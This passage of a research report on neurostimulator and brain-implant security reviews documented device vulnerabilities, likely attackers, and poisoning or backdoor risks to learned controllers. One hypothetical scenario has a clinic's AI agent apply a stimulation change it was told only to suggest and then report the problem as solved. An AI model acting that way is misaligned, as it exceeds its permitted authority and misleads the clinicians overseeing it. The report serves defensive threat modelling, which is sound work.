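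NVD's *CVE-2011-3386 Detail*, the official US record of the weakness, indicates that an attacker had to know the pump's serial number. Radcliffe thought the attack was hard to carry out and advised patients to keep using their pumps. Medtronic called the risk of deliberate tampering "extremely low" and said patients could protect themselves by switching off the wireless function. Radcliffe replied that patients could not switch off the function he had used.

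Another manufacturer handled a similar report differently five years later. In April 2016, Radcliffe told Johnson & Johnson about weaknesses in its Animas OneTouch Ping, a pump with a wireless remote control. Fortune (2016) reports that the company worked with him on the problem, discussed it with the FDA and wrote to patients.

In June 2019, the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect to certain Medtronic MiniMed pumps and make them deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it, either of which can be dangerous. Medtronic could not fix the pumps with new software, so it recalled them and offered replacements, according to FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that about 4,000 US patients were affected.

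The recall covered all four models listed in the record of Radcliffe's finding, which was almost eight years old by then. The FDA notice does not link the recall to that finding, so the recall may have concerned a different flaw. Either way, patients were still using pumps that nobody could update. A person with diabetes can switch to a new pump with a prescription, but replacing a brain implant's generator takes surgery.

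### The Abbott pacemaker recall of 2017

The largest security recall of implants began in August 2016, when Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, published a report on security weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation (Washington Times, 2017). Abbott then bought St. Jude and released two software updates for its heart implants in 2017.

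The second update led to the recall, which the FDA announced on 29 August 2017. It covered about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes most of the advisories discussed below. Its *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* credits the security company MedSec with finding the weaknesses, which affected pacemakers that communicate by radio. An independent firm confirmed that Abbott's new firmware, the software built into the device, reduced the risk.

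The "recall" was a software update, and neither Abbott nor the FDA advised removing the pacemakers. The update took about three minutes but required a visit to a clinic, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). The FDA asked doctors to discuss the risks and benefits with each patient at the next regular appointment and decide whether the update was suitable. There were no known reports of harm from the weaknesses.

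Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, called this the first such recall to affect implanted devices, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017). The recall showed that a manufacturer can repair a weakness in devices already implanted in hundreds of thousands of people, but that this can be slow, because each pacemaker stayed vulnerable until the patient next saw a doctor.

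### Neurostimulators and their programmers

The most direct evidence on neurostimulators comes from *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (2018), in which Marin, Singelée and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium studied a widely used commercial model from a leading manufacturer. They found that its radio messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated, so someone within radio range could read them or send their own commands. The researchers carried out several attacks that could have endangered a patient's safety and privacy.

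The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018) lists loss of sensation, disability and death among the possible consequences. Nobody has observed these worst cases in a patient; they are inferred from the ability to change the voltage. The researchers also warned that future implants may record brain signals that reveal private information, such as whether a person recognises someone. That concern applies most to closed-loop devices.

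The manufacturer had relied on its own secret communication method, which the researchers worked out without inside information. They concluded that secrecy is a dangerous substitute for security, and that manufacturers should adopt open methods that experts have tested thoroughly. They also proposed a scheme that would grant access to anyone who can touch the patient. Because they did not name the device or its maker, people outside the project cannot tell whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

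Later that year, researchers found a weakness in Medtronic's N'Vision, a portable programmer that clinicians use to adjust neurostimulators and implanted drug pumps. The programmer runs its software from a removable memory card. CISA's *Medtronic N'Vision Clinician Programmer (Update A)* (2018) warns that the card stores patients' personal and health data without encryption, and that a skilled attacker who got hold of the card could alter its software, which the programmer would then run.

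Exploiting the N'Vision weakness required physical access. Medtronic did not issue a software fix. It told hospitals to keep the cards under strict control, to accept replacements only from Medtronic and to return or destroy old ones. The advisory first appeared in May 2018 and covered only the exposure of patient data. In the update, CISA added the risk of altered software. A threat model based on the first version would have included the threat to confidentiality but missed the one to integrity.

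Security researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts found the N'Vision weaknesses. In August 2018, they told a conference in Las Vegas that an attacker could change the treatment delivered by a Medtronic heart implant or insulin pump. The Star Tribune reported that Medtronic had already acknowledged product weaknesses five times that year, and that Rios called the company slow and opaque in doing so. In March 2019, a US government alert covered about 750,000 Medtronic defibrillators and a programmer for heart devices, according to the Star Tribune's *750,000 Medtronic defibrillators vulnerable to hacking* (2019).

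In 2023, Medtronic reported a weakness in two apps that clinicians use to program nerve stimulators. CISA's *Medtronic Micro Clinician and InterStim Apps* explains that an app's custom password could reset to the default under certain conditions. Anyone holding the clinic's programmer could then have used the app without permission. CISA rated the severity at 6.4 out of 10, and Medtronic released a corrected version in February 2023.

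Even with full use of the app, an intruder could not have set stimulation outside the limits already established for the therapy. This safe envelope reduces the harm from a stolen or guessed password but does not eliminate it, because a setting within the limits can still be wrong for a patient at a particular moment.

### Home monitors and web services

Many people with heart implants keep a monitor at home that collects data from the implant and sends it to the clinic. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (July 2025) described weaknesses in two models. The monitors stored files without encryption and had a built-in account with an empty password. A third weakness could let someone with limited access crash a service or gain wider control. An attacker would have had to physically tamper with the monitor.

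Medtronic began sending automatic updates in June 2025, before the advisory appeared, and released the last of them by May 2026. In a bulletin, Medtronic (2025) rated the risk as low and said that exploiting the weaknesses would not directly harm patients. This assessment is reasonable for a monitor that only passes on data. In the example device, the phone app does the monitor's job but also delivers new versions of the controller to the implant, so a similar weakness there could affect treatment.

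The updated bulletin lists six weaknesses, one of which has an identifier from 2018, so old problems can stay on a manufacturer's list for years.

Medtronic has also reported weaknesses in the CareLink Network, the web service doctors use to monitor patients with heart implants. An attacker could have reached the service over the internet without being near a patient. In a bulletin updated in January 2026, Medtronic said the weaknesses could expose passwords and user information but affected only the non-medical part of the service. The company had seen no attacks.

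### Two wearable stimulators in August 2026

The newest cases involve wearable devices. Pulsetto, a Lithuanian company, sells one that stimulates the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with the heart and other organs. CISA published an advisory about the device on 11 August 2026. According to the official record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator Hidden Functionality* (2026), all versions accept undocumented commands over Bluetooth without authentication or encryption.

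Blue Goat Cyber's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator* reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range might be able to disable the device's electrical safety mechanisms or change its output. According to the record, Pulsetto did not respond when CISA asked it to help fix the problem, so the advisory's only recommendation was that users contact the company. Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-18844* (2026) describes the device as both a consumer and a clinical product.

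Two days later, CISA issued an advisory on the Flow FL-100, a headset that stimulates the brain through the scalp. Blue Goat Cyber's *Flow Neuroscience FL-100* reproduces the text. Every unit accepted the same undocumented, built-in credential. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew it could change the stimulation and override the safety limits. A.C. Buglione reported both this weakness and Pulsetto's. Unlike Pulsetto, Flow Neuroscience had an update ready, which users could install through its app.

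The Flow headset, like the example device, treats depression. The FDA approved it for moderate to severe depression on 8 December 2025, about eight months before the advisory, so approval did not guarantee that outsiders could not take control. The headset also had limits on its output, as a safe envelope requires, but an intruder could override them with the same credential. By contrast, the limits in Medtronic's 2023 apps still held after an intruder got in. A threat model should therefore record who can change the limits as well as what they are.

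A 2022 audit of wearable interfaces that read brain activity found more than 300 vulnerabilities. In September 2026, Tarkhani and colleagues published a paper on the security of brain interfaces that use AI.

### Where the weaknesses are and who finds them

The table groups the main cases by the part of the system they affected and gives the closest part of the example device.

| Part affected | Documented cases | Access an attacker needed | Closest part of the example device |
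|---|---|---|---|
| Implant or pump | Medtronic defibrillator (2008), Medtronic insulin pumps (2011 and 2019), Abbott pacemakers (2017), unnamed neurostimulator (2018) | Radio contact | Implanted generator |
| Programmer or clinician app | N'Vision (2018), Micro Clinician and InterStim X apps (2023) | The programmer or its memory card | Clinic programmer |
| Home monitor | MyCareLink (2025) | The monitor itself | Patient app |
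| Web service | CareLink Network (2026) | Internet connection | Cloud service |
| Wearable stimulator | Pulsetto and Flow FL-100 (2026) | Bluetooth range | Generator and its link to the app |

Weaknesses appear in every part of the system that stores data or receives commands. The security firm WhiteScope, where Rios and Butts worked, found the same in heart devices. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reports that the firm tested implants, home monitors and programmers from four large manufacturers and found vulnerabilities in all four companies' products. Some came from third-party software with publicly known flaws, so a manufacturer can introduce a weakness without writing any faulty code itself.

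A weakness in a programmer can matter more than one in an implant, because a clinic may use one programmer for many patients. Programmers are also easier to fix. Medtronic could correct its clinician apps with an ordinary update, whereas Abbott's patients each had to visit a clinic to have their implants fixed.

Outside researchers found most of the weaknesses described here, though Medtronic's report on its own apps is a clear exception. The public record therefore depends on which products researchers choose to examine and can obtain. Medtronic appears most often, but it is one of the largest device makers and researchers have studied its products repeatedly. The number of advisories about a company is a poor measure of its products' security, and a device with no advisories may be untested.

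None of the implant cases involved a controller that learns from patient data, and none involved false brain signals fed to a closed-loop device. The age of the devices probably explains this, since regulators in Europe and the United States approved adaptive DBS only in 2025. For those parts of the example device, a threat model has to be based on the design rather than on past advisories.

### Whether anyone has attacked a patient's implant

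No public source examined here confirms a malicious attack on a patient's implant. The broadest official statement dates from 2012, when GAO reported that the FDA knew of no such incident, only of demonstrations by researchers. Later statements each cover a single product. The FDA knew of no harm to patients from the weaknesses in Abbott's pacemakers in 2017 or Medtronic's insulin pumps in 2019, and Medtronic had seen no malicious use of the flaws in its home monitors.

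For the N'Vision programmer and the 2023 apps, CISA said that it knew of no public exploits, meaning no published method or tool for attacking the weakness. This does not rule out that someone had used a private one. For the home monitor and the Flow headset, CISA said that nobody had reported an attack to it. Both advisories also describe the weaknesses as "not exploitable remotely", but an attacker could reach the Flow headset by Bluetooth from across a room, so "remotely" appears to mean over a wider network such as the internet.

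In April 2026, intruders accessed data in the corporate computer systems of Medtronic, which makes brain implants. There are no reports that they attacked the implants themselves. The HIPAA Journal's *Medtronic Notifies 3.8M Individuals About April 2026 Cyberattack* reports that a group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and said it had taken more than nine million records.

In a statement updated in June, Medtronic (2026) said that it had found no effect from the breach on patient safety or on its devices' ability to deliver treatment, and that its corporate systems and products run on separate networks. The breach still shows that a threat model should include the manufacturer as a possible target, particularly if its servers can send new software to implants.

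### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

An attack enters the public record only if the patient or a doctor notices that something is wrong and suspects the device. Someone must then examine the device, find signs of tampering and report them. If any of these steps fails, the attack looks like an ordinary fault or a worsening of the illness.

The US system for reporting device problems was poorly suited to detecting security problems when GAO studied it. The FDA relied on others to recognise and report problems, and said that they often did not. Doctors are trained to look for clinical causes, so a report might describe chest pain and a fast heartbeat without mentioning that someone had recently reprogrammed the device. The reporting form had ten codes that could mark a security problem, but by April 2012 the FDA had not identified any security problems in implants through them.

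Manufacturers had to tell the FDA each year about defects described in the scientific literature, but GAO found that the annual reports for the defibrillator and the insulin pump left out the researchers' published demonstrations of attacks. A secret attack was even less likely to reach the FDA through these reports. The FDA planned to replace the reporting system, but GAO noted that the new one would still depend on people recognising security problems and reporting them.

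Engineers rarely examine failed devices for tampering. If a clinician restores the correct settings and the patient recovers, there is little reason to remove the implant or investigate further. If a patient dies, the device may be buried with them. The manufacturer usually carries out any investigation, and the FDA told GAO that details become harder to obtain over time. A device without authentication cannot distinguish forged commands from genuine ones, and any log it keeps may record both in the same way. Even clear evidence of an unauthorised change would not show whether it was malicious or accidental.

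A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none occurred when attacks are hard to detect. Suppose no attacks have been reported on a group of 465,000 pacemakers. If every attack is detected and reported, there were none. If each attack has only a 1% chance of being detected and reported, there could have been about 300, since that many attacks would still have about a 5% chance of producing no reports. The 1% figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real detection rate.

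An attack that suddenly disabled thousands of pacemakers would be hard to miss, so the lack of reports means that attacks on that scale have almost certainly not happened. A few subtle attacks, or a single attack on one person, would be much harder to rule out.

Detection would be harder still for the example device. A pacemaker that stops working can cause sudden collapse, but a depression implant that delivers the wrong stimulation may cause low mood, poor sleep or unusual confidence. Patients and doctors could reasonably blame low mood or poor sleep on the depression itself, and a patient might not report unusual confidence.

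## Who could hijack a device and what they would need

A weakness becomes a threat when someone has a reason to exploit it and a way to reach it. Researchers have had to work out who might attack a brain implant, because there is no confirmed attack on a patient to learn from.

### From "neurosecurity" to "brainjacking"

Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno (2009) gave the subject its first name in *Neurosecurity*, defining the term as the principles and methods of computer security applied to neural engineering. They wrote that an adversary might try to alter, block or eavesdrop on neural signals. These attacks roughly correspond to the loss of integrity, availability and confidentiality. Good engineering, medical trials and ethical review can make a device safe and ethically sound, but in their view none of these ensured that it would withstand deliberate misuse.

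Researchers quoted in Mind Hacks' *Ghost in the machine* (2009) called the risk to patients at the time "very low" but expected some future hackers to have no qualms about targeting neural devices. Mind Hacks compared the implants of the day to televisions, because anyone with the right remote control could change the settings and designers assumed that only the owner would want to.

Neural engineer Justin Williams said in 2009 that the devices then available were not susceptible to attack and that fear of future risks should not hold up progress, according to the University of Wisconsin's *The next hacking frontier*. A 2018 KU Leuven study found that at least one commercial neurostimulator was susceptible, although that model may not have been on sale in 2009.

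*Brainjacking*, a 2016 paper by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues at Oxford, was the first detailed review of the risk of hijacking from a neurosurgical point of view. By then more than 100,000 people had received deep brain stimulation.

### Blind and targeted attacks

Pycroft and colleagues divide attacks by how much the attacker knows about the patient. The simplest attack that needs no such knowledge, called a blind attack, is to switch stimulation off. Patients could usually switch it back on, so Pycroft and colleagues expect little more than annoyance in most cases. But a sudden stop can cause serious rebound symptoms in some disorders, including Parkinson's disease and obsessive-compulsive disorder. An attacker might also run down the battery or permanently disable the generator, and the patient would then need surgery to replace it.

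The most serious blind attack would damage brain tissue. To do this, the attacker would first have to get around the built-in limits that most generators have. A blind attacker might instead only read the stored data, which on most generators includes the patient's name, diagnosis and doctor's details.

A targeted attack uses knowledge of the patient's illness and of where the electrodes are. Depending on these, an attacker might be able to worsen movement in someone with Parkinson's disease, increase pain in someone whose implant treats chronic pain, weaken impulse control, or provoke fear or crying. Pycroft and colleagues infer these possibilities mainly from effects that clinicians have seen in patients. The attacker might get the medical details by breaking into a records system or deceiving hospital staff. Data stolen in a blind attack could also help to prepare a targeted one.

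The paper treats reward learning as the greatest concern. Some experimental treatments stimulate a region that helps the brain learn from rewards, and an attacker with enough control might use it to reinforce chosen actions. The attacker would need continuous control of the implant and a way to watch the victim, both over a long period. Nobody has shown that an outsider could steer a patient's behaviour like this. Few patients had electrodes in that region in 2016, but the number may grow because the recent depression trials in San Francisco and Shanghai both stimulated areas involved in reward.

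Pycroft and colleagues call several of these attacks "highly speculative" and say that some would need access that most attackers could not realistically get. They think attacks that change a device's settings are unlikely to kill directly. They found no evidence that anyone had tried one, and they consider any individual patient extremely unlikely to become a target. A later article, *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, keeps the same division and also describes an attack on a DBS system as "currently hypothetical".

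In *The latest cyber security threat?*, written for general readers, Pycroft went further than the review. He wrote that controlling behaviour would be difficult, but that a "sufficiently determined attacker could manage it". The review's more guarded judgement fits the evidence better, because reports of side effects show what stimulation can do to some patients but don't show that an outsider could produce a particular effect in a particular person.

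### The system part by part

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent map of where an attacker could interfere with brain-computer interfaces, the wider family of devices that read from or stimulate the brain. It starts from a cycle in an earlier survey, *Security in BCI* (2019), which follows recorded signals out of the brain and stimulation back into it, and redraws that cycle as a line from the brain to the cloud. Some of its authors work at institutes devoted to neurosecurity, and much of the map concerns attacks that are possible in principle.

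Someone could attack the supply chain before any patient has the device, by tampering with an implant during design, manufacture, software loading, shipping or storage, or by swapping it for a counterfeit. A hidden circuit can stay inactive until a particular signal triggers it, so ordinary tests may miss it. Outside medicine, intelligence agencies have intercepted network equipment in transit and fitted it with monitoring hardware, and one type of contactless access card turned out to contain a secret way to bypass its protections. Bagley and colleagues recommend that each device carry a unique digital credential from its manufacturer and reject any software without a valid digital signature.

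The skull gives an implant some protection because it weakens electrical signals and makes some kinds of interference harder. But an implant can do more damage to brain tissue than a wearable device, and any equipment that connects to it adds its own weaknesses. Bagley and colleagues are more pessimistic about the worst case than Pycroft and colleagues were, and think that a stimulator capable of provoking a prolonged seizure could kill. Whether an attack could kill probably depends on the device and the patient, and neither group had a real attack to examine.

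The programmers and phones used to control implants are ordinary computers. Some phone makers stop issuing security updates after a couple of years, and Bagley and colleagues doubt that they would accept liability for an attack on a brain implant, so the burden will probably fall on the implant's developer. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) write in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* that older medical devices treat any access as authorised. Such a device cannot tell a psychiatrist from a visitor who has picked up the tablet that controls it. If a phone passes updates to an implant, something also has to check that nobody altered them on the way.

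In the cloud, one break-in can affect many patients. An intruder who obtains the hosting company's administrator passwords can bypass every login the implant's manufacturer set up. False records can also go unnoticed for months and end up in training data or clinical decisions. If a system depends on the cloud while it stimulates, even a slow server could become a safety problem. The example device avoids this last risk because its fast loop runs entirely inside the body.

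The last part of the system is the person, who may choose weak passwords and trust the wrong messages, as with any computer. With a stimulator, an attacker could also change how careful the person is. Bagley and colleagues suggest that stimulation might make someone more trusting or more willing to take risks, even without precise control over their thoughts. They infer this from research on how the brain makes decisions. No experiment has shown it with a hijacked device, but it is consistent with what clinicians have seen of mood and impulse control.

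These parts also affect one another. For example, a stolen credential could help an attacker forge the proof of identity that supply-chain checks rely on. Assessing each part separately would miss this connection.

### What changes when the controller is a learned model

Pycroft and colleagues thought that closed-loop control might improve security, because a device that needs fewer manual adjustments could have a programming method that is harder to reach. They also saw that it would give attackers more to exploit, since anyone who can influence what the device senses can change how it stimulates. A learned controller adds to this risk, because an outsider could change the stimulation through the training data or an update as well as the sensed signal, without issuing a command.

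False sensor input is the most direct of these. In 2023, according to Bagley and colleagues, researchers used radio signals to inject false brain activity into equipment that records through the scalp. They did this in three applications, including a virtual keyboard and a drone control system, without access to the software. A strong enough signal could override the user's real brain activity in the recording. The equipment did not stimulate anyone, and leads inside the skull should be harder to reach. But in a closed-loop implant, the same kind of false reading would change the treatment.

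A fixed threshold rule has this weakness too, but a learned model's response to a false reading can be much harder to predict. In experiments on brain-controlled spelling systems, changes too small for a person to notice made the model output any letter the researchers chose.

An attack through corrupted training data would work more slowly. In the example device, anyone who can alter the recordings or mood ratings used for retraining can influence the next version of the controller without touching the implant. In studies of scalp recordings, altering a small fraction of the samples was enough to plant a hidden response in a model that still performed normally on clean data. *Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation* lists a missed seizure alarm as one possible result of malicious input.

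Research on large language models suggests that the number of bad samples an attacker needs stays almost constant as the dataset grows, so a large dataset would not dilute their effect. Bagley and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for models of brain data but advise developers to assume that it does. They also warn that engineers could mistake slow, deliberate corruption for the natural drift of brain signals.

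A tampered update could do the most harm, because firmware controls more of the device than any programmer can. A counterfeit version might remove the limits on stimulation. Pycroft and colleagues raised this problem in 2016, but said that no DBS generator could yet receive new firmware over the air. A learned controller needs more frequent updates, and they are harder to inspect because a new version of a model is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, whereas a clinician can read a new threshold.

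Researchers have already adjusted learned models remotely. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (2026) describes adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) that responds to movement. Its decoders, the models that interpret brain signals, were optimised remotely. Compared with conventional DBS, the adaptive system improved typing speed and reduced involuntary movements, and remained effective over 14 months.

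False signals and corrupted training can do less harm if the generator enforces safe stimulation limits separately from the model, because stimulation then stays within those limits whatever the model outputs. This does not protect against an update that rewrites the limits.

### Strangers and criminals

Schroder and colleagues expect the average patient to face mainly low-skilled, opportunistic attackers, and well-known people to face more targeted attacks.

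A stranger nearby usually has little to gain, but Pycroft and colleagues warn that the motive need not be rational. In 2008, people attacked a website for epilepsy patients, using flashing images meant to trigger seizures, apparently for their own amusement. To hijack an implant, a stranger would need one that does not check who is sending commands, some technical skill or someone else's tool, and time within radio range. If the implant can be reached through the internet, the attacker does not have to be nearby.

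Criminals who want a ransom need to control something the victim will pay to get back. Ransomware usually locks data, but Bagley and colleagues describe a version that would stop a deep brain stimulation (DBS) device from stimulating until someone paid. They cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks on all kinds of targets from January to September 2025, nearly 50% more than the year before. The average payment has risen as attackers concentrate on valuable targets. The World Economic Forum's *The neurosecurity stack* (2025) also lists ransomware among the risks of cloud-dependent neurotechnology.

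A criminal would probably attack a manufacturer or hospital rather than one patient at a time, because a single break-in could affect many people and an organisation can pay more. Patients would recover from an attack faster if the manufacturer could wipe and reinstall their implants' software remotely, but that function would also be a valuable target.

### People close to the patient

Threat models for medical devices usually describe a skilled outsider. In *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things*, Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar (2026) argue that this leaves out abusive partners, relatives, carers and guardians. These people need no hacking skill. They can use the ordinary controls if they own the phone or the account, know the password, or force the patient to reveal it.

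DBS systems often come with a controller for use at home, called a patient programmer. According to Straw and colleagues, many of these have no password, because a password could delay life-saving care. Parents and carers often have access for good medical reasons, so a manufacturer cannot simply limit access to the patient.

An abuser could gain power over the patient by switching off treatment, locking the patient out, or studying the device's history to infer where the patient has been. The abuser could also make small changes and insist that nothing is wrong, which would leave the patient doubting their own symptoms. The clinician's limits would still apply in most cases, but they may allow the treatment to be switched off. A patient also cannot remove a brain implant the way they could put away a watch or a phone.

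These examples are hypothetical for brain implants, but Straw and colleagues cite a UK case in which someone assaulted their partner by remotely giving them an overdose through a connected insulin pump. The pump was not an implant, but the case shows that someone at home can use a device that delivers treatment to cause harm. Straw and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of people will be exposed to interpersonal violence during their lives.

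Patients may also alter their own devices. Next Nature's *The next hacking frontier* (2009) raised the possibility that patients would "self-prescribe" elevated moods, and *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* lists self-hacking as a safety and security concern. Patients' control over their treatment is one of the things a threat model should protect, so the model should not treat every patient who alters a device as an adversary.

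### Insiders and states

An employee of the manufacturer, the hosting company or a clinic already has access that an outsider would have to steal. They might misuse it for money, because of a grudge or under pressure from someone else. Schroder and colleagues mention that a clinician's access could be misused to send unfiltered commands to an implant. An engineer who can release new controllers could affect far more people than a clinician could. Either kind of misuse would be easiest in an organisation where one person can make a change without anyone else's approval.

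A state might want information about a person or a way to incapacitate them. In 2016, Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the US National Security Agency, said the agency was looking at biomedical devices such as pacemakers as a possible source of intelligence. The Intercept's *NSA Looking to Exploit Internet of Things, Including Biomedical Devices, Official Says* (2016) reports that he described the work as theoretical research, called such devices perhaps a niche tool and said there were easier ways to keep track of people. Pycroft and colleagues recount that US Vice President Dick Cheney had the wireless function of his defibrillator disabled while in office, reportedly for fear of assassination.

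States have the money and skill to interfere with a supply chain. They can also collect encrypted brain recordings now and wait for better methods of decrypting or interpreting them. Schroder and colleagues imagine a breach of a standard device incapacitating key workers across a society. Far more people would need to have the same networked implant than do today, so the scenario is of little use for judging the risk to current patients.

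### Manufacturers that misuse their own access

A threat model that considers only hijacking would miss a manufacturer that uses its own valid access against a patient's interests. The manufacturer does not need to exploit a technical weakness, because it designs the controller and decides when to update it. It might gain by selling data, making patients more dependent on a paid service, or tuning the controller to improve a figure used in its marketing. There are no reports of a neurostimulator manufacturer using stimulation against patients' interests.

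Bagley and colleagues consider ordinary consent rules inadequate for brain data because people cannot foresee everything a company may one day infer from their recordings, and because trading in data from a closed-loop device comes close to trading in influence over the mind. Bagley and colleagues describe proposals to give companies enforceable duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, like those of doctors and lawyers.

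Other companies may also gain access, for example through app stores. *App Stores for the Brain* (Bonaci, Calo and Chizeck, 2015) describes how Emotiv and NeuroSky introduced the idea of app stores for their headsets, which read brain activity. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a literature review, reports that scholars have also named governments and unethical employers as possible culprits, though only in speculative scenarios.

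A manufacturer can also harm patients by withdrawing support for their devices. *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* warns that this may happen when a company becomes insolvent or decides that a device is outdated. A controller can work against its user even when nobody intends it to, which is the main concern of *When Certificates Fail* (2026).

### An AI agent with valid credentials

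An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with some independence. There are no reports of an agent holding credentials to control a brain implant, so this case is hypothetical.

*Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* reports that dystonia symptoms fell by 74.9% when machine learning guided the programming and by 63.3% when experts did it alone. Results like these give clinics a reason to delegate programming to AI. *Literature-Guided Minimax Optimization of Virtual Epilepsy Neurostimulation* (2026) tests a large language model that proposes stimulation settings, but only for a simulated brain. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (2025) discusses agents that adjust how independently they act to suit the task.

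Suppose a clinic lets an AI agent use its programmer account for the example device. The clinic instructs the agent to review recordings and suggest changes for the psychiatrist to approve, but the account can also apply changes. One night a patient's depression score worsens, and the agent applies a change instead of suggesting it, then reports the problem as solved. No human attacker is involved, and the agent does not have to break in. The implant accepts the command because the credentials are valid, and the log shows an ordinary session by the clinic.

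The account let the agent do more than its instructions permitted. Schroder and colleagues recommend separate logins for viewing data and for changing settings. With only a viewing login, the agent could still make a bad suggestion, but the psychiatrist would have to apply it.

### Mapping the example device

To map a device, an analyst lists who may command each component and what that component must trust to work properly, then looks for published weaknesses that could break that trust. In the table below, the weaknesses in the sensing lead, the controller and the supply chain come from Bagley and colleagues. Most of the others follow Schroder and colleagues' categories.

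| Component | Who may command it | What must be trusted | Published weakness class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing lead | Nobody, although its signal influences the controller | That the signal comes from the patient's brain | False signals, shown in equipment that records through the scalp |
| Stimulating lead | The generator | That the generator delivers only permitted pulses | None separate from the generator's |
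| Implanted generator | The psychiatrist, the patient within a narrow range, and the controller within its limits | The check on who is sending commands, and the hardware as delivered | Unauthorised changes to settings; supply-chain tampering |
| Learned controller | The manufacturer, by releasing a new version | The training data and the tests before release | Corrupted training data; hidden responses |
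| Patient app | The patient and anyone the patient allows | The phone and the person holding it | Any access treated as authorised; updates altered on the way |
| Clinic programmer | The psychiatrist and authorised staff | Staff accounts and the tablet's software | Access broader than the user's task requires |
| Cloud service | The manufacturer's staff and the hosting company's administrators | Employees, stored records and the process for approving updates | Stolen administrator credentials; malicious updates |

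The evidence is stronger for unauthorised commands, which researchers have demonstrated on a real neurostimulator, than for false signals and corrupted training. Studies of those two attacks have mostly used scalp recordings, and none has involved a stimulating implant.

The cloud service uses the patient's daily mood ratings to retrain the controller, so anyone who regularly has the patient's phone could influence treatment by entering false ratings, without opening the stimulation settings. This route is easy to overlook because the rating looks like a diary entry. The effect of false ratings would probably be larger if the manufacturer trained a separate controller for each patient than if it trained one controller on data from thousands of patients.

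Recordings, mood ratings and updates all pass through the phone, so the system's security depends heavily on it. The generator could reduce this dependence by checking the manufacturer's signature on every update itself. A compromised phone could then delay an update but not alter it unnoticed. The signature would not protect against an insider who changed the update before the manufacturer signed it.

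## When the controller pursues the wrong objective

An implant can harm its user even when every part works and every command is genuine, if its controller has a misaligned objective, meaning a target that differs from the user's welfare. Passwords and digital signatures don't prevent this harm, because nobody has broken in. Even well-meaning designers can choose such a target, because the controller needs something it can measure many times a minute, and no sensor measures welfare.

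### The gap between proxy and welfare

Engineers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that the controller optimises in place of the outcome they want. For an implant, the proxy may be the strength of a brain rhythm, a computed depression score or the patient's own mood rating.

In *When Certificates Fail*, Jasmeet Singh Bindra of the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi formally distinguishes the user's welfare from the objective that engineers train a system on. That objective is something they can calculate, such as how often the system classifies a signal correctly. Bindra writes the user's welfare as W(x, a), where x is a segment of recorded brain activity and a is the system's output, which may be a decision to stimulate. Welfare depends on whether the output respects the user's intentions, preserves clinically important information, degrades safely when noise disturbs the signal and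 protects private facts about the user. The system that does best on the training objective may not be the one with the highest W.

The idea becomes simpler for a controller that chooses among a few settings. Let P(a) be the average value of the proxy under setting a, and W(a) the patient's welfare under it. The controller selects a_P, the setting with the highest P. The patient would do best under a_W, the setting with the highest W. The cost of the wrong objective is then:

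W(a_W) − W(a_P)

A controller that maximizes a proxy loses no welfare whenever the proxy and welfare peak at the same stimulation setting, even if the proxy is a poor measure of welfare at other settings. The loss can be large if the proxy tracks welfare well over most of the range but keeps rising after welfare has started to fall.

A fixed threshold rule also relies on a proxy, since it treats a weak beta signal as a sign that the patient needs less stimulation, but it does not search for settings that score better. A learned controller can try many settings and keep those that score well, so it is more likely to find ones that improve the proxy but not the patient's welfare.

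Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Some say it is how a person feels, and others say it is getting what they want. Still others say it includes goods such as health and close relationships, whether or not the person values them. A threat model can avoid settling the dispute by listing outcomes that would normally count as harm on any of these views, such as an injury, a lost job or a debt the patient later regrets.

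### Learned controllers and who has tried them

Much of the research on learned controllers for DBS uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts itself to increase its total reward. The reward is a proxy for what the controller is meant to achieve. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, describes rewards for DBS that balance symptom relief against energy use. Saving energy helps the patient, because replacing a battery takes surgery. But someone has to decide how much tremor to accept for a longer battery life, which is a value judgment that data alone can't settle.

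Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test in people, described in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, with four Parkinson's patients and a research-only Medtronic implant. Between monthly clinic visits, the team trained the controllers on recordings from earlier visits, so no controller had to learn by trial and error on a patient in real time. Training still requires data on the effects of different settings, so the method allows early sessions in which stimulation strength varies at random within a set range. A second model, also built from past data, predicted how well each new controller would perform, which helped the team choose which ones to test at the next visit.

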